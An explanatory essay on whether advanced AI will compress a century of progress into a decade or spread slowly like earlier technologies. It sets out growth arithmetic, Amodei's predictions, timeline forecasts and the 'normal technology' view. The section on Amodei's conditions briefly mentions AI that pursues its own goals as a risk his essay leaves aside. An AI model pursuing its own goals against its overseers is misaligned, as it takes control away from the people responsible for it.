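# Economic transformation from advanced AI: a century of progress in a decade, or slower change

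## Background: growth, automation and the two views of AI

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how much it will speed up growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts scenarios into annual rates, which range from about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth to growth of 30% a year. Some of the people who build AI expect rapid change. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Many economists and some computer scientists expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, the computer scientist Arvind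 Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

The two camps disagree mostly about how fast advances in AI will raise output and living standards, rather than about how capable AI will become. Will Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, expects to see artificial general intelligence in his lifetime and doubts only that businesses will adopt it without cost and friction. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and may well accelerate growth, but he expects the large gains to come late. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to the weight economists give to bottlenecks in production.

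As of December 2026, the leading AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the companies that develop them and do a growing share of those companies' research.

### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. If a country's only business is a bakery that sells 100,000 loaves at $4, its GDP is $400,000. If the bakery raises the price to $4.40 the next year and sells the same number of loaves, GDP at current prices rises by 10%. Real GDP, which removes the effect of rising prices, does not change. GDP per person is GDP divided by the population. When real GDP grows by 3% and the population by 1%, real GDP per person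 grows by about 2%. This is an average, so it would rise by the same amount even if one family received all the extra output.

Capital means the durable things people make to produce other things, such as the bakery's ovens, building, delivery van and ordering software. The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. If the bakery has $100,000 left after paying for flour and electricity, and pays $60,000 of that in wages, the labour share is 60%. The other 40%, which goes to the owners, is the capital share. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) list steady growth in output per person and a roughly constant labour share as the two regularities of industrial economies that AI might break.

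Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. When the bakery keeps the same staff and the same ovens, rearranges the shifts and turns out 5% more bread, its TFP has risen by 5%. Economists usually write this as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is real output, K is capital, L is labour, α is a number between 0 and 1 that equals the capital share in competitive markets, and A is TFP. In growth rates, the growth of Y is approximately the growth of A, plus α times the growth of K, plus (1 − α) times the growth of L. Take α as one third, and let capital grow by 3% and labour by 1%. Together they account for 1.7% growth in output. If output in fact grew by 3%, the remaining 1.3% is TFP growth.

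Nobody observes A directly. It is whatever the inputs don't explain, and Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, quotes an earlier economist's label for it, the "measure of our ignorance". It includes new technology, but also better laws, better management and measurement errors. Jones calculates that TFP contributed 2.0 percentage points of the 2.5% annual growth in output per hour in American private business between 1948 and 2013. (His method credits to TFP the extra machinery that firms install because technology has improved, which makes the share larger than the simple formula above would.) Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, explain that a new idea can help every farmer at once because using it does not use it up, whereas an extra tractor helps only one.

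A task is a unit of work, and a job combines many tasks. A baker, for example, kneads dough, watches the oven, orders flour and deals with complaints. Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines, so an electric mixer automates the kneading but not the baker's other tasks. Farming has been automated in several stages. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe a progression from people with hoes to horses with ploughs, then tractors, then tractors that steer by satellite. They treat AI that writes software as the latest case of automation.

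The last term does the most work in the arguments about AI. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers or producers replace one thing with another when relative prices change:

elasticity = − (% change in the ratio of quantities) / (% change in the ratio of prices)

Left and right shoes have an elasticity of substitution of zero, because people buy one of each however cheap left shoes become. Two brands of the same table salt are near the opposite extreme, since buyers take only the cheaper one. Most goods fall in between, and the dividing line is 1. Below it, a good's share of spending shrinks as the good becomes more plentiful. If the elasticity is 0.5, for example, and one good becomes 1% more plentiful relative to the other, its relative price must fall by 2% before people will buy the extra amount. Food's share of spending shrank in this way. Trammell and Korinek contrast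 food with factory-made goods, which easily replace handmade ones and took a larger share of spending as factories produced more. The effect of AI on the whole economy depends a good deal on whether its output behaves like food or like factory goods. If it behaves like food, its share of total spending will shrink as it becomes more abundant, and growth will come to depend on the things that remain scarce.

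### The growth record

For most of history income per person hardly moved. According to estimates that Jones takes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, GDP per person in Western Europe and the United States together was $590 in the year 1, $780 in 1500 and $1,240 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. Growth between 1500 and 1820 averaged 0.15% a year, a pace at which income takes about 460 years to double. The rate then rose to 1.24% a year between 1820 and 1900 and to 1.94% between 1900 and 2006. For the world as a whole, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) finds that average GDP per person rose by 1,271% from 1820 to 2020, or about 1.3% a year.

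US GDP per person has grown at a surprisingly steady rate in modern times, averaging about 2% a year as it rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. The rate varied somewhat, from 2.5% a year between 1950 and 1973 to 1.8% between 1973 and 1995. The Great Depression cut GDP per person by nearly 20% in four years but had no lasting effect, and by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period, but none of them moved growth away from about 2% for long.

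The slow camp often reads this as a forecast for AI. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) gave the usual explanation: new ideas get harder to find, so the economy needs a steady supply of great inventions just to keep growing at 2%, and AI may be the next one. But Jones called this the worst case, and admitted to a professional bias in its favour after a career spent studying that line. He expects AI to change things profoundly over the next 25 years.

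There are two reasons to be careful with the 2% line. First, it covers only one country over a short period. The world's growth rate has clearly risen over five centuries, which is why Trammell and Korinek warn against treating constant growth as a fact of nature. Second, the line may overstate how fast the economy would grow without AI. Fernald and Jones studied American growth in output per hour between 1950 and 2007, which was about 2% a year. They attributed 0.4 points of it to rising education and 1.2 points to a rising share of workers doing research across the advanced countries. Neither can rise forever, so only the remaining 0.4 points, which came from population growth, looked sustainable to them in the long run. If they are right, an AI that only kept growth at 2% would be making a large contribution, even though the growth rate would look unchanged.

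### From growth rates to levels of income

If income grows at an annual rate g for n years, it increases by a factor of (1 + g)^n. Over ten years, income grows by a factor of 1.22 at 2%, 2.6 at 10%, and 4.0 at 15%. To multiply income by M in n years, an economy needs an annual growth rate of M^(1/n) − 1.

This gives "a century of progress in a decade" an exact meaning, at least for income. A century of 2% growth multiplies income by 7.2. Doing that in ten years takes annual growth of 7.2^(1/10) − 1, or about 22%. Income would grow as much each year as it does in a decade at 2%. The economist Matt Clancy, whom Rinehart quotes, similarly calculates that ten years of 20% growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary growth, roughly the change from covered wagons to rockets.

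The table starts from $75,000, the approximate GDP per person of the United States that Amodei uses, and leaves out inflation.

| Growth per year | Income multiplied after 10 years by | $75,000 becomes | Years to double | Equivalent years at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 | $91,000 | 35 | 10 |
| 4.7% | 1.6 | $119,000 | 15 | 23 |
| 10% | 2.6 | $195,000 | 7.3 | 48 |
| 15% | 4.0 | $303,000 | 5.0 | 71 |
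| 22% | 7.2 | $543,000 | 3.5 | 100 |
| 30% | 13.8 | $1,034,000 | 2.6 | 132 |

The bottom row is the usual threshold for explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) defines it as world GDP growth of 30% a year, about ten times the historical rate. That figure measures total output, while the 2% in the historical record measures output per person, but population growth hardly matters at 30% a year.

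A scenario is easier to judge if one picks the level of income first and works out the growth rate afterwards, because rates are hard to picture. "AI could give us 15% growth" sounds like a strong year in a booming economy, and a person may agree to it without noticing that ten years of such growth would quadruple average income. With an average income of $303,000, one can ask what people would buy, how many more houses, operations, restaurant meals and flights there would be, and who or what would provide them. Once a level seems believable, the growth rate can be calculated by choosing a date for reaching it.

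The exercise also shows that growth below 10% a year could still be exceptional. Rinehart, a sceptic about explosive growth, says that merely doubling productivity would be groundbreaking. If income doubles in 15 years, it grows by 4.7% a year. That is more than twice the American average since 1870 and well above the fastest period in Jones's tables, 2.55% a year from 1995 to 2001. An economy could therefore grow faster than in any sustained period of its modern history and still fall far short of a century of progress in a decade.

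The effect of a growth rate also depends on how long it lasts, so two forecasts with the same growth in 2030 can imply very different incomes in 2050. Ten years of 30% growth, for example, would make people almost fourteen times as rich. Many forecasts for AI describe a one-time gain spread over some years, after which growth falls back to its old pace. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* gives an example in which a 7% addition to GDP over ten years raises annual growth by 0.68 percentage points, from 2.07% to about 2.7%, until 2035, when the boost ends. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay also predicts a temporary speed-up, possibly a dramatic one, but has growth settling afterwards at a steady rate higher than the old one.

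### Discoveries, health and GDP

"Progress" can mean new discoveries, better health or growth in measured GDP, and each can speed up without the others. Amodei's claim of a century of progress in a decade is about biology and medicine. He says he is less confident about economic growth than about inventing technologies, because human constraints and complexity affect an economy more.

A medical discovery improves health only once it reaches people. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine against smallpox in 1796, but the disease did not disappear until the 1970s, after nearly two centuries of manufacturing, transport, persuasion and government campaigns. AI might speed up both discovery and distribution, but it would have to speed up each separately, because making laboratory research ten times faster would not by itself bring treatment to a village without a clinic.

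Health and GDP also do not always rise together. Over the twentieth century, on Amodei's round figures, life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75, a little less than double. American income per person grew about eightfold in the same period. "A century of progress" is thus a different quantity on each measure, and there is no fixed way to convert one into the other. For example, patients would benefit greatly from a cheap, single-dose vaccine against an illness that now needs years of costly treatment. GDP would include the small price of the vaccine but no longer include sales of the treatment, and although people who stay well can work more, GDP does not directly count their additional years of life. Conversely, firms that use existing AI to process invoices and insurance claims at a tenth of the cost can raise GDP without any scientific discovery or improvement in health.

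A forecast of slow growth is therefore compatible with large hopes for AI. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of an economics journal, makes such a forecast but also suggests that AI research might give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more for human well-being than any effect AI has on output. Amodei would be right about medicine and the economists right about GDP if most cancers became curable within ten years of powerful AI while American growth stayed at 2.5%.

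## State the fast view precisely: Amodei's century of progress in a decade

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives, though people often read it as a forecast of when AI will transform the world. Amodei assumes that powerful AI will come reasonably soon and asks how much could change in the following 5 to 10 years. His main claim could still be right if powerful AI arrives in 2040 rather than 2027.

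Amodei was wary of making the claim. He wrote that AI companies that talk up the benefits of AI can look like propagandists, and that this was one reason Anthropic had said little about those benefits. The worry is fair because his company gains when customers and investors expect great things from AI, so his reasons for the claim matter more than his position at the company.

### What counts as powerful AI

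Amodei calls powerful AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition has six parts, and he counts the 5 to 10 years in his forecast from when AI meets all of them.

| What powerful AI must be able to do | Systems of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outperform a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Met in mathematics, close in programming, not shown in most other fields |
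| Use every channel open to a person working remotely, including video, mouse, keyboard and internet, with more skill than the best humans | The channels exist, but the skill is uneven |
| Work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Largely met in software |
| Operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, without a body of its own | Partly met |
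| Run as millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Speed met; the number of copies depends on the supply of chips |
| Let those copies work separately or together, as human colleagues would | Met in form, since AI agents already work in large teams |

Models in 2024 already easily met the speed requirement, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about 20. Amodei expected there to be enough computing power to run millions of copies of a model by about 2027.

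The best evidence on the first requirement comes from mathematics. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. Ten months later, Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI is nearly as advanced in programming. By January 2026 it was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But as Amodei points out, software engineers also test, install and manage programs, so an AI that wrote all the code would still not be doing the whole job.

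The gaps appear in more ordinary work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports predictions from the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Presumably AI can't do either yet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls having argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030.

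### When it might arrive

In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2026 he thought it was possibly one to two years away, with a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few years. His main reason was a feedback loop. AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation of AI, and he thought that in as little as one to two years, one generation might build the next without human help.

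A recent forecast from the AI Futures Project relies on the same loop. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate when a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires superiority only in most relevant fields, so their forecast implies that powerful AI is at least as likely by that date.

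Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. This is a narrow basis for such an early date, because the estimate covers only one company and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times. But several simpler extrapolations also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the forecasters recently underestimated the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave under a 4% chance of one this large by November.

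Erdil expects a longer wait. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation presumably includes physical work that Amodei's powerful AI need not be able to do, so Erdil might accept an earlier date for powerful AI. The date matters for planning, because Amodei's century of medical progress would be complete between 2032 and 2037 if powerful AI arrives in 2027, but between 2045 and 2050 if it arrives in 2040.

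### Returns to intelligence

Economists often ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same. The answer depends on what is scarce. An air force with ten planes and ten pilots gains nothing from an eleventh pilot. Amodei proposes that we likewise ask how much faster or better a task gets done with more intelligence, and what limits the task once intelligence is plentiful.

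Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six spent waiting for experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would finish in six years, about 1.7 times as fast. To finish in one year, it would also have to shorten the experiments, run many of them at the same time, or need fewer of them. A tenfold speed-up in science therefore cannot come from faster thinking alone, and Amodei relies on all three of these methods as well.

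Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to build, and people take time to reply. Many experiments must also run in sequence, because each depends on the result of the one before. So a large project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

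A lack of data can limit progress just as much. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Amodei uses "intrinsic complexity" to describe chaotic systems, in which tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. He suspects that an economy behaves somewhat like this, so he doubts that even a very powerful AI could centrally plan one.

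Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear has greatly limited the effect of nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both technologies work. An AI with good values would not simply override such constraints, since it would not want to break laws or harm people. Physical laws are the last item on the list and the only absolute constraint. For example, nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase each bit of information.

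### Why change would be neither instant nor negligible

Amodei rejects the idea of a Singularity, in which a superior intelligence keeps improving itself and solves every scientific and practical problem within days or even seconds. His country of geniuses would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments. He also rejects the opposite view, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because data and social factors limit the pace of progress. He takes this view seriously, noting that two careful thinkers, Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias, have raised it, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems, some of them social, on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could direct work in the real world. This is a judgement, which he supports with a detailed argument only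 for biology.

That argument leads him to an estimate between the extremes, of at least ten times the usual rate of important discoveries. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The two differ in how much has to happen in sequence. If a cure takes five year-long experiments in a row, nobody can have it in one year. But an AI with enough laboratories could pursue a thousand different cures during the same five years.

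Amodei also separates the short run, when obstacles limit what intelligence can achieve, from the long run, when intelligence can gradually be used to get around them. Researchers who must test a drug on live animals today might develop a method that gives the same information from cells in a dish. Physicists who lack data can build the instrument that collects it. Even human constraints can loosen, for example if AI helps improve the clinical trial system. In his account, only the laws of physics are absolute limits. He thinks the key question is how fast all this happens and in what order.

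Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, has since written that the early stages of the singularity have begun. He wrote this in *Import AI 477* (2026), introducing the text of his October 2026 speech to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Clark seems to mean rapid change as AI starts to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. That is compatible with Amodei's view and very different from the transformation within days that Amodei dismissed.

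### The predictions, area by area

Amodei is much surer of some predictions than of others, and people who quote the essay often lose the difference.

| Area | What he expects within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | How confident he is |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | 50 to 100 years of progress, including prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, an end to most cancer, and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan | His "basic prediction", though he expects to be wrong about details |
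| Neuroscience and mind | The same compression of progress, with cures for most mental illness | About as confident as for biology, but very uncertain about conditions that stem from the structure of the brain |
| Economic development | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries, with unprecedented growth possible | Optimistic about health, "hopeful, though not confident" about growth |
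| Peace and governance | Democracies may gain the upper hand; courts and public services could improve | Much less confident; some ideas may be "unrealistically utopian" |
| Work and meaning | People stay economically useful for a time, but eventually the present economic system stops making sense | Admits to having no clear answers |

Amodei is less confident where the main obstacle is people rather than experiments. In politics, people also work against each other, so AI that helps one side can help the other too. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy by itself.

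He became more pessimistic about work between the two essays. In 2024 he expected that as long as AI did only 90% of a job, people would concentrate on the remaining 10%, become more productive and earn more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about risks, he bets fairly strongly against so smooth an outcome. He argues that AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did and covers so many kinds of mental work that displaced workers will struggle to find similar jobs. Developers can also train each new model to do what the last one did badly, which removes the gaps that people would otherwise fill. He suggests that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, even while growth accelerates.

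Amodei also expects wealth to become highly concentrated. He puts the total value of labour at $60 trillion a year. If one company supplied a quarter of that labour at a fifth of the human cost, its revenue would be $3 trillion a year, or 5% of the total. Someone who accepts the fast view's prediction of high output may therefore still fear for most people's incomes.

### The conditions

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which everything goes right. Amodei leaves aside accidents, misuse and AI that pursues its own goals, and he writes near the end that he does not know whether this world is realistic. Even the medical prediction, the firmest part of the essay, assumes that no catastrophe comes first. His two essays therefore do not give a probability that the century of progress will happen. To get one, a reader would have to multiply the chances that powerful AI arrives, that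 society handles it well, and that Amodei is right about the speed-up. Purely illustrative chances of 80%, 70% and 50% would give 28%.

In footnote 10 of the 2024 essay, Amodei says powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI, but he thinks this will matter less than one might imagine. Each increase in intelligence helps less once data, experiments and people limit progress. His 2026 emphasis on the feedback loop is consistent with this view, because the loop can bring powerful AI sooner without speeding up biological processes such as cell division.

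Amodei also gives a social reason for moderation. He thinks the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society could absorb without extreme turbulence, and he considers a fairly tame future better.

### How the growth figure changed

In 2024 Amodei described 20% annual GDP growth as a "dream scenario" for developing countries, and stressed that it would not happen by default. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI, and half from the spread of new technologies. His precedent was the growth of about 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. He gave no comparable figure for rich countries. The closest he came was in a footnote about American pensions and health care for the elderly. He wrote that he had heard an extra 0.5 to 1 percentage point of productivity growth would transform the finances of these programmes,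 and suggested that AI's effect could be much larger.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that his earlier essay had suggested sustained growth of 10–20% a year might be possible. He no longer mentioned developing countries, and a few pages later he used the same range in discussing American billionaires' fortunes. This matters because a poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere. The United States already uses most of them, so the East Asian record gives little support for 10% growth there.

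Amodei's 2024 prediction of a compressed century covered only biology, medicine and neuroscience. In 2026 he broadened it, writing that a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade" is likely if the world deals with the risks. A century of economic progress in a decade would take growth of about 22% a year, and only the top of his range for growth comes close. He does not derive that range from an economic model in either essay, so it is best read as an informed guess.

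Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought growth could reach 30% a year or more, perhaps with several doublings of the economy in a single year. He differed from Amodei mainly in the role he gave to self-improvement. He expected automated AI researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, and the resulting superintelligence to build robots and factories that replace human labour in general. He allowed that regulation and other social friction might delay the boom.

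Clark's numbers have changed the most. In 2025 he predicted growth of 3–5% and rejected the 20–30% some enthusiasts expected, partly because the physical world is slow to change, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. In his IMF speech in October 2026 he cited a figure of $44 trillion for the US economy by 2030. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) quotes him admitting that this sounded "very outlandish" but arguing that it follows if the technology keeps improving. That report and Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) both describe the figure as a forecast by Anthropic's internal models.

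EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) takes its headline figure from the most extreme of three scenarios. In the modest one, GDP reaches $34.1 trillion. The scenarios match those in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). In that paper, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI in the extreme case, and 1.6% higher in the modest case. Dividing $44.4 trillion by 1.32 and $34.1 trillion by 1.016 both give a GDP without AI of about $33.6 trillion. The paper states that the scenarios are not predictions and attaches no probabilities to them.

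In the extreme case, annual growth rises from a lower rate to 15% by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts current American output at over $30 trillion. Going from $30 trillion to $44.4 trillion in four years takes average growth of about 10% a year. Output would rise by just under half, so The News International's "nearly double" overstates the increase.

Clark told his audience that such an expansion would require new industries and inventions, but in the model most of the gain comes from AI taking over almost half of today's cognitive work. Faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1%, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. Even so, the $44 trillion is an estimate of how much output might rise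 if machines took over existing office work very quickly, and it is weak evidence for a century of discoveries in a decade.

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. They calculated that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would require growth of 16.6% a year, which is within Amodei's range.

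### Too cautious or too optimistic

Some critics also think Amodei expects too little. They ask why AI progress would pause at roughly the level of the best human scientists. In their reading, he pictures a million AIs that are somewhat smarter than a Nobel laureate and perhaps 100 times faster, then assumes that their number and abilities barely change for 5 to 10 years. AI that improves itself could become far smarter and more numerous. It could apply more intellectual effort to a single obstacle than humanity has ever spent on one subject, and it could build robots to run experiments or factories to make more chips. These critics don't see how anyone can be confident that the obstacles would keep slowing progress.

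Amodei in effect replies in footnote 10 that intelligence keeps increasing, but each increase achieves less. This is convincing for delays that nobody can shorten, such as the years needed to see whether a treatment slows ageing. It is weaker for obstacles he expects intelligence to get around, and outside biology he hardly estimates how long that would take. Korinek and colleagues' model seems to support him, since physical tasks limit research in it, but they assumed this limit from the start. They also left out rapid advances in robotics and, largely for that reason, stopped at 2030. The critics could therefore be right about the later part of the decade even if Amodei is right about its first years.

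Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the opposite criticism in a 2025 essay, arguing that without a change of approach, Amodei's "country of geniuses" would be a country of yes-men. He compared AI models to excellent students, who answer the questions they are given but seldom ask one that nobody had thought of. He argued that great scientific advances often come from doubting what everyone else takes for granted, and that training a model to give expected answers does not teach it to doubt.

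The results of 2026 disprove a crude version of this, in which AI can only rearrange answers that people already know, because nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had agreed on its importance, so the proof is little evidence of whether AI can find the next problem worth solving. Lifland and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by tracking "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run. When they fit their model to METR's estimate, AI typically matches a median human researcher in taste by September 2026. But this is an inference from a model, and Wolf was not thinking of median researchers.

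Wolf's point casts more doubt on some of Amodei's predictions than on others. People have already asked how to cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease, and they can give those questions to an AI. The difficulty is thinking of the questions that need answering along the way. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes the delay as proof that smarter researchers would have got there sooner. That is true only if they would also have thought to ask what else CRISPR could do, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 do not test the ability to think of such questions.

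## State the slow view precisely: AI spreading like earlier technologies

Wolf doubts that AI can do everything Amodei expects of it, but the best-known argument for slow change would hold even if it could. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes the economy only when people use it, and that people, firms and governments change slowly. They expect the large effects to take decades. Their September 2025 companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that this forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about it, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 do little to refute it.

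### From a new model to a changed economy

The argument distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and using those products. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits use into early adoption and later adaptation, when organisations and laws change.

| Stage | Example from programming | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas, computing costs |
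| Applications | An AI code editor | Trials of whether professionals work better with the product | Unreliable results, the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each person or team | Economic statistics | Reorganisation of work, laws and norms |

The argument depends least on the limits on methods. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for example, and might be overlooking something equally good now. But Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

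Applications develop more slowly because many of them have to learn from real use. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied better data. But this took over two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive. Much of what companies know is also in people's heads, so an AI product may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

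Reliability is a further obstacle. Suppose an AI agent succeeds on 70% of tasks. A firm can hand those tasks over if they are always the same ones, but if the agent has a 30% chance of failing on any task, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan made this distinction in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, and reported his team's measurements of models that three leading companies released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. That figure depends on how the team combined ten or more metrics, so it is less informative than the contrast with accuracy.

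Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, the two authors collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child mistreatment. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool sold by the health software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

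Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan said in July 2026 that it had not really started even in software engineering, an early adopter. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of an engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast. For further gains, firms would have to reorganise how they decide what to build and how they test, install and maintain it.

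He expects people to have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now". Amodei's timetable ends about a decade or more before that if powerful AI arrives in 2027, but at about the same time if it arrives in 2040.

### What "normal" does and does not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They claim that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They do not claim that AI is mundane or that its social effects are predictable. They also use "normal" as a recommendation that people treat AI as a tool and stay in control of it.

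Critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that machines taking over ever larger parts of human occupations would be highly abnormal. Both objections are reasonable, but they concern the kind of change AI brings, so someone could accept them and still expect the change to take 30 years.

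The authors at first dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading very fast as a cognitive bias, but by September 2025 they thought it had a real cause. People took up the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections faster, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and each user has to decide whether to use it. They think this makes diffusion slightly faster but makes it feel much faster.

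The second change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it. In July 2026 Narayanan said that companies could achieve it in the lab, though this would not immediately put people out of work. He also said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes future effects very different from past ones. The September guide concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. This is a large exception. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, so the hardest test of the theory may come soon.

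In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) kept the main claim that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They used the piece, published in November 2026, to announce a new research organisation that will study what slows AI's effects. They also cited Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example of the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. That description is a little unfair to Amodei, who lists the obstacles himself, and fits Aschenbrenner better. Amodei disagrees with them mainly about how quickly intelligence can find a way around the obstacles.

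### Electric motors and computers

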